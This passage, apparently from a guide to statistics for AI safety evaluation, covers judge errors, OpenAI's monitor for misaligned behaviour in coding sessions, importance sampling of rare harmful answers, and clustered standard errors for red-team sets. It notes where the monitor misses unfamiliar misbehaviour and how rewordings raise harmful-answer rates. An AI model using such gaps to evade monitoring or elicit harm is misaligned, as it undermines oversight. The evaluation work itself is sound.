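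The restriction makes the estimate less variable but biases it when the true error rates lie outside the intervals. Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for the simpler case where the tester fixes *s* and *f* at single values. If those values are slightly wrong, the constrained estimate can still be more accurate in small samples, where noise is the larger problem. With enough data, the unconstrained estimate is more accurate, because its noise keeps shrinking while the constrained estimate's bias remains. The false-positive rate again matters most when failures are rare.

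In tests on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from the model Alpaca-7B, the method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that did not divide the data into groups. Matching that reduction without the method would take roughly 10% more human labels. Sorting the answers into groups by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few human labels. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that sorting answers into bins by score brought most of the benefit in human evaluation.

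For very rare failures, bounds estimated from a small sample are too wide to help much. Suppose people label 500 passes and the judge wrongly flags five of them. The 75% interval for the false-positive rate is about 0.7% to 1.8%. If the measured failure rate is 1.1%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.5%. The tester also has to assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both samples. Both should contain answers from the same model to the same kind of prompts, because a judge's false-positive rate can differ between sources as much as it did in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

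### Twenty-one transcripts, each classified ten times

Severe failures are so rare that it can be hard to measure how often a judge detects them. OpenAI uses a monitoring model to rate misaligned behaviour in its internal coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI tested the monitor on 21 real transcripts that its staff had labelled as severity 3, running it ten times on each. The GPT-5.5 system card reports a recall of 97.6%, which corresponds to 205 of 210 classifications.

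If these were 210 independent cases, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 94.5% to 99.2%. But the ten classifications of each transcript are not independent, because they share whatever makes that transcript easy or hard to recognise. The five misses could have come from five transcripts that the monitor missed once each, or from one that it missed five times out of ten. In the second case, the standard error calculated from the 21 transcript averages is 2.4 points, and the 210 classifications give about as much precision as 41 independent ones. A later section explains clustered standard errors like this one.

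The larger uncertainty is about transcripts that OpenAI did not have. Repeating the classification shows how consistent the monitor is on these 21 transcripts, but it adds no new kinds of misbehaviour. With only five misses in total, the monitor must have caught each transcript at least half the time. If the 21 were independent draws from all severe transcripts, there could still be up to 13% of severe transcripts that the monitor catches less than half the time (95% upper bound). The true recall could therefore be well below 94.5%.

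The 21 test cases may also be easier than average to detect. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor has already rated 3 or 4. If the test cases came from that review, they were selected partly by the monitor's own ratings, and its measured recall would be too high for the same reason that Gemini's was on posts that Bluesky had already flagged.

Recall was much lower on the 63 transcripts that OpenAI labelled as borderline severity 3, which the monitor rated at 3 or above only 69% of the time. If borderline transcripts outnumbered clear ones three to one, as they do in OpenAI's two sets combined, recall would be about 76%. OpenAI then tested how the monitor would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour by removing the relevant category from its instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3, the level at which people usually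 review them. That result is a better guide than the 97.6% to how well the monitor would catch a new kind of severe misbehaviour.

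## Sampling rare failures on purpose and weighting them back

OpenAI had only 21 clear-cut transcripts to test its monitor on because severe misbehaviour is rare. Rarity also makes failure rates hard to estimate. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, a tester needs about a million independent answers to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the failure rate, and nearly all of them will be passes.

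Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed to estimate a rare failure rate. The tester draws answers from a source that fails much more often, calculates how much more likely the source was to produce each answer than the model being tested, and weights the answer down by that factor. The sample has as high a share of failures as a set balanced by outcome, but the tester can use the weights to recover the real failure rate.

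### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how often rare failures occur when a tester repeats the same request. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, and had five small open models answer each one 10,000 times. They also collected one "greedy" answer per request, for which the model always picks the most likely next word. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as a failure.

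| Model | Requests that failed with one greedy answer | Requests that failed at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B's greedy answers failed on five of the 313 requests, but the model can fail on about 230 of them. It failed on fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but the ranking reversed once each request had over 1,000 samples.

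Some of these failures could be false alarms by the judge, but the result for Olmo limits how many. If every flag on Olmo's answers were a mistake, the judge's false-alarm rate would be about one in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms would flag only about 18% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B, so most of the 74.0% must be real failures.

The experiment took more than three million answers per model. Importance sampling is meant to estimate the same probabilities with far fewer.

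### The estimator

For a given request, let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives the answer *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the judge counts that answer as a failure and 0 otherwise. The probability of failure on this request is the total probability of all the failing answers:

*p* = sum over all *x* of *P*(*x*) · *h*(*x*)

The tester samples *n* answers from an altered model, which gives the answer *x* with probability *Q*(*x*). Each failure counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), the likelihood ratio, instead of as 1:

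estimate of *p* = (1/*n*) × sum over the sampled answers of *h*(*x*) · *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)

The answer *x* comes up with probability *Q*(*x*), so the average of one term over repeated samples is

sum over all *x* of *Q*(*x*) · *h*(*x*) · *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) = sum over all *x* of *P*(*x*) · *h*(*x*) = *p*

The *Q*(*x*) cancels, which makes the estimate unbiased. This is the inverse-probability weighting of Horvitz and Thompson, applied to answers instead of survey units.

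The cancellation works only if *Q*(*x*) is above zero for every failing answer the original model could give. This requirement, called the support condition, is the counterpart of the rule that every case in a population must have an inclusion probability above zero.

Language models suit this method because the tester can calculate both probabilities exactly. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the tester can run the same answer through both models and divide one probability by the other.

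Angell and colleagues create the altered model by shifting the original model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They can mix some of the original's token probabilities into the altered model's, which guarantees the support condition. They can also have the altered model write only the beginning of an answer and the original finish it, so that later tokens don't affect the weight.

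### When a few answers carry all the weight

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. With *n* independent samples, its variance is

(1/*n*) × ( sum over all *x* of *P*(*x*)² · *h*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) − *p*² )

This sum becomes very large if *Q*(*x*) is tiny for some answer but *P*(*x*) is not. Suppose a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, gives harmful answer A 0.02% of the time, and gives harmful answer B 0.08% of the time, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. The table compares 500 samples from this model with 500 from two altered versions, both of which fail half the time.

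| Model sampled | Chance of A | Chance of B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02% | 0.08% | 1 | 1 | 0.141 |
| Altered, even | 10% | 40% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0045 |
| Altered, lopsided | 49.999% | 0.001% | 0.0004 | 80 | 1.13 |

The even version makes both failures 500 times as likely, so both have the same weight. Its 500 samples are about as informative as 500,000 from the original model. The lopsided version fails just as often, but almost always with answer A. Its standard error is eight times that of direct sampling.

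The tester would probably not notice. In 99.5% of tests, B never appears among the 500 samples. The estimate is then about 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate, and the standard error calculated from the data is only 0.0009 percentage points. In most of the other tests, B appears once, with a weight of 80, and the estimate jumps to about 16%. The estimator is unbiased because the average over all tests is exactly 0.1%, but hardly any single estimate is close to that.

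The best possible altered model would never refuse and would give A and B in their original one-to-four ratio. Each answer would then have a weight of 0.001, so a single sample would give the exact failure rate. But building it requires knowing all the failures and their probabilities, which is what the tester wants to find out.

Real answers are much longer, and each answer's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability only 5% higher than the altered model does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. The altered model therefore has to fail often while otherwise staying close to the original. Angell and colleagues tried combinations of settings on a tenth of the requests, chose the one with the lowest estimated variance, and used it for all 313.

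### Results on the 313 requests

The estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples from the altered model are enough to estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. With 500 direct samples, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures. The comparison excludes the samples used to choose the altered model.

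Angell and colleagues also tested the method on flattering agreement with the user and on invented facts, using 20 innocent questions designed to invite each. Importance sampling did at least as well as direct sampling at every sample size, and the gains were largest where failures were rarest.

However, direct sampling is a weak check when failures are rare. A request that failed once in 10,000 samples gets a direct estimate of 1 in 10,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also selected on the outcome by leaving out requests that never failed in the 10,000 samples. A request with a true failure probability of 1 in 50,000 has an 18% chance of failing at least once and being included, and its direct estimate is then at least five times the true probability.

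Some published estimates are far too small to check. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated failure rate is 5 in a trillion. A tester would need about 200 billion direct samples to expect one failure. The estimate would look just as precise if the altered model had missed the most likely way for Phi-4 to fail.

Even an accurate estimate applies only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok 3, rewrite 309 of the requests (it refused the other four) in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated failure probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite.

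The worst of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked with fresh direct samples. They took 100 requests and drew 100 answers to each. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least once on 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%.

### Rarer failures and under-coverage

The lopsided model in the example suffers from what Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call under-coverage, meaning that it gives some failures too little probability compared with the original. They split the variance into two parts. With *r* as the share of the altered model's answers that fail,

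variance = ( *p*² / *n* ) × ( (1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r* )

The first part is large when the altered model rarely fails. *D* measures how much the relative frequencies of its failures differ from the original model's. It is zero when the frequencies match and has no upper limit. In the example, the first part is 1 for both altered versions, while the second part is zero for the even version and about 64,000 for the lopsided one.

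Yang and colleagues train the altered model in rounds. Each round pushes it towards the failure, with a penalty for moving away from the original. They strengthen the penalty when the weights in the current sample become too uneven. Their method needs a measurable signal that rises as the model gets closer to failing but, unlike Angell and colleagues' method, it doesn't need examples of the failure, which may be too rare to collect. If the signal doesn't rise for one way of failing, the penalty can't correct for that.

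A check for uneven weights can't detect this problem in the 99.5% of lopsided tests in which B never appears, because every failure in those tests has the same weight. Yang and colleagues warn that a sample with even weights doesn't prove that the altered model covers the failures the sample missed.

To test their method on very rare events, the researchers needed cases with known probabilities. In most cases, the event was a particular token appearing in a short text by GPT-2 Small or Gemma 2, two small models. These models assign the token a probability at every step of an ordinary sample, even if they never write it, so the researchers could calculate reference probabilities as low as one in a billion.

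For 60 such events on GPT-2, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 128 samples from the trained model typically gave estimates within a factor of 15 of the true probability 95% of the time. For events below one in ten million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computing than direct sampling, even counting the training. For common events, training takes more computing than it saves. Estimating one event with a probability of 0.26% took 96 samples instead of 1,156, but used about 59 times as much computing in total.

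Coverage also gets harder when a failure can happen in more ways. The method needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than direct sampling when three given words had to appear in a fixed order, but at most 196 times fewer for events of the same kind that allowed any order. Harmful behaviour can take far more forms than three words can, and nobody yet has realistic failures this rare, with known probabilities, to test the method on.

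The best estimator depends partly on how the tester scores errors. Under squared relative error, an estimate of zero scores 1 and an estimate ten times too high scores 81, which favours methods that usually miss the failures. Yang and colleagues instead measured how many powers of ten separate the estimate from the truth. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied a related problem in which the model always picks the most likely next token and the rare event depends on the input. Their method often did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which is arguably the better kind of error for a safety decision.

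### Failures that change when amplified

A company that trains a model to be safer still has the earlier, less safe version. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between the two. They trained the open model Qwen3 8B to write more secure code, then reversed the training's effect on token probabilities and continued past the earlier model until insecure code became common. The parameter *a* sets the strength of the reversal. It is −1 for the safer model, 0 for the earlier one, and positive when the reversal goes past the earlier model.

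The method judges only one batch of 1,024 answers, at a setting where failures are common, and extrapolates back to the rare rate. It therefore needs to know how quickly the failure rate changes with *a*. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing answers, so

slope of log failure rate = average, over the sampled failures, of the slope of log *P*ₐ(*x*)

where *P*ₐ(*x*) is the probability of answer *x* at setting *a*. The token probabilities give the slope for each sampled failure, so one batch supplies both a failure rate and a direction. The extrapolation then assumes that the log failure rate follows a straight line. In one batch at *a* = 4.5, 124 of the 1,024 answers failed, or 12%. If the slope were 1.5, going 5.5 units back to the safer model would give a rate of about 0.003%. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change that result threefold.

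In an earlier paper, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) fit the line through judged batches at several settings. Reichherzer and colleagues avoid the extra labels by choosing the setting with an unlabelled scan of how far the altered model has moved from the earlier model.

Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a separate direct count, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. As a cross-check, they also weighted the same 1,024 answers by likelihood ratio. This usually worked for short expressions, where the failure takes a single form, but it sometimes went badly wrong for whole functions, which can be insecure in several ways. The table shows five of the twelve results for functions. Its second column gives the share of the directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified ones.

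| Failure rate by direct count | Failures also seen under amplification | Extrapolated rate, as a multiple of the direct one | Weighted rate, as a multiple of the direct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 2.9% | 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 |

The first row shows the lopsided example in a real model. The amplified model failed in different ways from the safer one, and the weighted estimate was 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct rate, so the problem could not be seen from the error bar. In the second row, a rare failure that happened to appear once dominated the estimate and made it far too high.

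Extrapolation was closer than weighting in all three rows with low overlap, but it was still eight times too low in one of them, and it was five times too high in a case where weighting worked well. It isn't guaranteed to be right on average, because the log failure rate may not follow a straight line. A tester can't use the overlap to choose between the two methods, since measuring it requires the direct count that both are meant to avoid. However, a large gap between the two estimates is a sign that at least one of them is far off.

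### Sampling only from the original model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses the original model instead of an altered one. The model writes many answers in parallel and pauses at set points. At each pause, a program sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies some from small groups and drops some from large ones. The copies share the weight of their group, so the group's total weight stays the same.

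Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and 98 look harmless while two look suspicious. The program generates 50 continuations from each group. Each continuation from the harmless group has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each from the suspicious group has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the suspicious continuations end in a failure and none of the harmless ones do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

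The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, because every continuation comes from the original model and no weight is lost on average. But the grouping affects precision. In a test on toxic stories from a very small model, with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best groupings used the model's internal activations early on and a toxicity score later, and were about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many samples. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient.

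A twofold gain is much smaller than the gains reported for altered models. But in the same test, results from Liu and colleagues' version of the Angell method varied so much between runs that it would have needed about 1.6 times as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. The test used only one prompt, and Liu and colleagues were evaluating a rival to their own method. They report that their best grouping was on average only 1% from the direct estimate, but the direct estimate is based on 13 failures in about a million samples and could easily be off by a quarter or more.

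The method's advantage is clearest when the definition of failure changes. For another story prompt, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from about 0.004% to 0.029%. Using the old samples, their best groupings gave estimates within about 2% of the new direct estimate, while the version of the Angell method gave one that was 58% too low. A model altered to produce the old failures rarely produces the newly included ones. Safety policies change often enough for this to matter, and a company could apply a new policy to its old samples without rerunning the test.

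### Forecasting from the worst cases

All these methods estimate how often a model fails on one request, but a deployed model may receive billions of requests. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate a failure probability for each of many test requests, then extrapolate from the highest ones to predict the highest failure probability among a much larger number of requests.

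If a share *F* of requests have a failure probability of at most *t*, and *n* requests arrive independently, the chance that at least one exceeds *t* is

1 − *F*ⁿ

This is the formula for repeated attempts at one prompt, with new requests in place of attempts. A direct calculation like this can't predict anything worse than the worst request in the test. Extreme value theory makes it possible to extrapolate further, because under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of curves.

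Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, 100 have a failure probability of at least 0.01%, ten of at least 0.1%, and one of at least 1%. Each tenfold rise in the threshold cuts the number of requests that meet it to a tenth. If the pattern holds up to 10%, a set of 10,000 requests should include about one with a failure probability at least that high.

The forecast depends on the test requests resembling those in deployment. Jones and colleagues hope that past requests will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest building test sets from earlier use or small trial releases. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that the forecast is usually too high, which is the safer direction. It can be too low when the test set misses a rare group of requests on which the model often fails. If such a group makes up one request in 10,000, a test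 of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it, and the other requests may give no sign that it exists.

Angell and colleagues tried a forecast of this kind with their 7,725 rewritten requests. They randomly assigned 30% to a test set and used the rest as a simulated deployment, and the predictions were accurate. But each original request had 25 rewrites, so almost every request that appeared in the deployment also had rewrites in the test set. A harder and more realistic trial would keep all the rewrites of a request in the same set.

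The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently. If someone shares a prompt that works, thousands of people may send it on the same day. *F*ⁿ treats each of those requests as a fresh draw from the old mixture, so the forecast would be too low.

Testers of driverless cars have used importance sampling on test inputs for years. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016), researchers built a statistical model of human driving from 1.3 million recorded miles, changed it to make dangerous encounters more frequent, and weighted the simulated crashes back to their natural frequency. This shortened the tests by a factor of 300 to 100,000. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) added an automatic search for the best way to make other drivers' lane changes riskier. In *Dense reinforcement learning for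 safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations. The weights are only as accurate as the model of normal traffic. No comparable public model exists of what users ask chatbots, but a company can oversample risky conversations from its own logs and correct for it, as OpenAI's researchers propose.

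## Test questions that share a passage or a source

Weights can correct a failure rate for how testers chose the cases, but they don't correct the error bar for cases that resemble one another. In a reading test, for example, several questions usually share a passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Five wrong answers about one passage give a tester less information than five wrong answers about five different passages.

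Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, adapted a remedy from the social sciences to language-model tests in 2024. His method keeps the assumption that test questions are random draws from a larger, unseen population. For a reading test, he assumes that the draw picks passages, each with its own group of questions, called a cluster. The clusters are independent of one another, but the questions within a cluster are not.

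### The clustered standard error

Write *n* for the number of questions, *s*ᵢ for the score on question *i*, and *s̄* for the average score. Miller's formula for the variance of the average is

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/*n*²) × sum over clusters, and over pairs of different questions *i* and *j* in each cluster, of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

and the clustered standard error is its square root. The ordinary variance is the square of the standard error for independent questions, which for pass-or-fail scores is practically the binomial one. The second term corrects it. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, it multiplies their distances from the average, counting each pair once in each order. The product is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the average and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Dividing by *n*² turns the variance of a sum into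 the variance of an average.

Suppose a failure scores 1, a pass scores 0, and the failure rate is 20%. Two failures on the same passage contribute 0.64, two passes contribute 0.04, and one of each contributes −0.16. If the questions were independent, 4% of pairs would be two failures, 64% two passes and 32% mixed, and the contributions would average to zero. When failures cluster on difficult passages, there are more matching pairs and the correction is positive.

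Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is calculated from the squared ratio of the two standard errors.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error, in points | Clustered standard error, in points | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
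|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a much less precise average. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

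### The design effect

When all clusters are the same size, a formula shows where the extra variance comes from. Suppose each cluster has *m* questions, every score has variance σ², any two scores in the same cluster have correlation *r*, and scores in different clusters are uncorrelated.

The variance of the sum of all *n* scores is the sum of their variances, *n*σ², plus a covariance of *r*σ² for every ordered pair within a cluster. Each question has *m* − 1 partners, so there are *n*(*m* − 1) such pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives

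variance of the average = (σ²/*n*) × ( 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* )

The factor in brackets is the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the design effect. With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 333 independent ones. The standard error is √3, or about 1.73, times what it would be if all 1,000 questions were independent.

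Adding questions about the same passage soon adds little information. If *r* is the correlation between scores on questions that share a passage, *m* questions about one passage are worth *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent questions, which cannot exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred questions about one passage are worth fewer than two questions about separate passages.

The formula also gives the correlation behind Miller's MGSM result. A ratio of 1.88 means a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 with ten versions of each problem. The ten translations of a problem therefore gave about as much information as 2.8 different problems.

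### Paraphrases, translations and variants of one attack

Red teamers often produce large test sets by writing many versions of a smaller number of attack ideas. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, writes 20 versions of each, and finds that a model fails on 5% of the 2,000 prompts. The binomial standard error, which assumes the results are independent, is 0.49 percentage points. If results for versions of the same idea have a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 8.6, the effective sample size is about 233, and the standard error is 1.43 points.

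A test with no failures needs more care. The clustered formula, like the binomial one, then gives a standard error of zero, and the results contain no information about the correlation. If all 2,000 prompts were independent, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.15% (3/2,000) on the failure rate. If only the 100 ideas are independent, the tester can safely claim a bound of about 3% (3/100).

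The tester also has to decide what the clusters are. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends clustering by the unit of randomisation, such as the passage of text. In a red-team set, that unit might be the attack idea or the person who wrote it. One participant in Gray Swan's contest supplied 63 nearly identical attacks across 21 scenarios, so grouping the attacks by scenario would have treated copies of one idea in different scenarios as independent.

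Some test sets have two overlapping groupings. For example, Anthropic's 2025 test of its Constitutional Classifiers applied many jailbreak techniques to the same ten forbidden questions, so attempts can resemble each other because they share a question or a technique. A tester who wants to generalise to other forbidden questions has only ten clusters, however many techniques the attackers combine. A common solution is to calculate the variance once with each grouping, add the two results, and subtract the part counted twice. With only ten questions, this variance estimate would itself be very uncertain.

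### More passages, more questions or more answers

As the earlier comparison of 5 and 150 responses per prompt showed, more answers per question reduce the variation between answers but not the variation between questions. Shared passages add a third source of variation. With *C* passages, *m* questions on each and *K* answers to each question,

variance = (variance between passages)/*C* + (variance between questions on one passage)/(*Cm*) + (variance between answers to one question)/(*CmK*)

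The table uses invented variances of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04 for the three parts, which fit a failure rate of 20%.

| Passages | Questions per passage | Answers per question | Total answers | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 5,000 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.65 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 1.79 |

Collecting ten times as many answers barely improves the estimate, while spreading 500 answers over 500 passages gives a better estimate than any other design. Writing new passages takes more work than rerunning a model, which may be why testers so often rerun the model instead.

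Repeating each question helps more when the model's answers are more random. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between answers to the same question averages 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. If a multiple-choice test requires no written reasoning, the tester can get the full reduction without repetition by using the probability that the model assigns to the correct option.

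Miller advises against turning down the model's temperature until it gives the same answer every time. On a true-or-false test with the same even spread, a model at temperature zero would always choose the likelier option. Every question would then score 0 or 1, and the variance between questions would triple from 1/12 to 1/4. One answer per question would be no more informative than before, and collecting more answers would no longer help.

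### Two models on the same questions

Dependence helps a tester who compares two models on the same questions. Both models tend to fail on the hard ones, so much of the luck in choosing the questions cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. For models A and B with standard errors *SE*_A and *SE*_B, the standard error of the difference is

√( *SE*_A² + *SE*_B² − 2 × correlation × *SE*_A × *SE*_B )

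where the correlation is between their scores on the same question. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular tests.

Suppose model A fails on 50 of 500 independent questions and model B fails on 35 of the same questions, a difference of three percentage points. If the tester has only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is 1.76 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. In the individual results, both models fail on 25 questions, A alone on another 25, and B alone on ten. The correlation between the models' results is 0.56, the paired standard error is 1.18 points, and the difference is about 2.5 standard errors from zero. Only the 35 questions on which the models disagree provide evidence about which is better.

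Taking several answers per question helps more when comparing two models on the same questions than when estimating a single model's average, because pairing removes much of the variation between questions but not the randomness in the answers. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest difference a tester can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten.

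Clusters still matter in a paired comparison, because one model may do better on a whole passage. Miller's paired version applies the clustered formula to the differences between the two models' scores. Pairing also doesn't remove the bias from choosing questions that one of the models has already failed.

### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Small tests have become common because difficult, realistic tasks are expensive to write and check. FrontierMath, for example, has about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

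Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests to measure how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). On the smaller tests, the normal intervals contained the true accuracy much less often than their stated confidence level. So did bootstrap intervals, which measure the spread of the average by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the test's own results.

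Two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, worked well. The Wilson interval contains every rate *p* within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself, so it still has some width when the observed rate is zero. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely and updates this with the test results. A third alternative, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, was wider than necessary.

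The normal 95% interval is least reliable for rare events. If a model fails 1% of the time and a tester asks 100 independent questions, 37% of such tests show no failures, so the interval has zero width. Across all such tests, the normal interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with five questions per cluster, from 10 questions in two clusters to 300 in 60. Miller's clustered intervals were too narrow on the small tests, because a few clusters give a poor estimate of how much clusters vary. With a single passage, the clustered formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, because the deviations from the average sum to zero. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. Bayesian intervals were also the only ones that did well on small tests in simulations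 of paired comparisons.

These simulations favour the Bayesian methods because the true accuracies came from the distribution that the methods assume, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tested mismatched assumptions and report that the Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal intervals.

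That reassurance doesn't apply to very rare failures. The usual Bayesian 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so after 100 passes and no failures it runs from 0.025% to 3.6%, which excludes a true failure rate of 0.01%. Testers of rare failures should use an interval that can include zero, such as Wilson's or a Bayesian interval of the most probable values, or report only an upper bound.

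One bootstrap method for clustered data resamples whole clusters, and another, the hierarchical bootstrap, also resamples the items inside each one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026), which studies text classification where the same person wrote several of the texts, finds that the hierarchical bootstrap is more accurate when each person wrote a moderate number of texts but overestimates uncertainty when each wrote only a few.

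### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates all these sources of variation together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend a type called the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form,

log odds of a correct answer = ability of the model + easiness of the question

where the easiness values follow a bell curve whose width the data determine. Results from many models help to estimate how hard each question is, which makes the estimate for each model more precise.

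The NIST report applies this to 22 models and three benchmarks. The hierarchical model's estimates of accuracy over the wider universe of questions were similar to those from simple averages, but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions, such as the bell curve, which testers can only partly check.

Testers can also use the model to decide what kind of data to collect. A set of AI models scored about 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the AI models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On the logical arguments, scores differed less between questions, and answers to the same question varied more. To get a better estimate, a tester should therefore favour new questions for the table task, while repeated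 answers are more useful for the logic task.

For AI agents, another source of variation is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted hierarchical models to about 31,000 runs on 22 benchmarks. Their reliability measure runs from 0 to 1 and shows how far a ranking reflects lasting differences between models:

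reliability = *M* / ( *M* + *T*/*n*ₜ + *S*/*n*ₛ + *R*/(*n*ₜ*n*ₛ) )

*M* is the variance between models, *T* the variance from how well particular models suit particular tasks, *S* the same for scaffolds, and *R* the remaining variance. The test has *n*ₜ tasks and *n*ₛ scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, the contributions of *T* and *R* shrink toward zero, but *S*/*n*ₛ stays the same. If *S* is as large as *M* and the test uses two scaffolds, adding tasks cannot raise reliability above 0.67.

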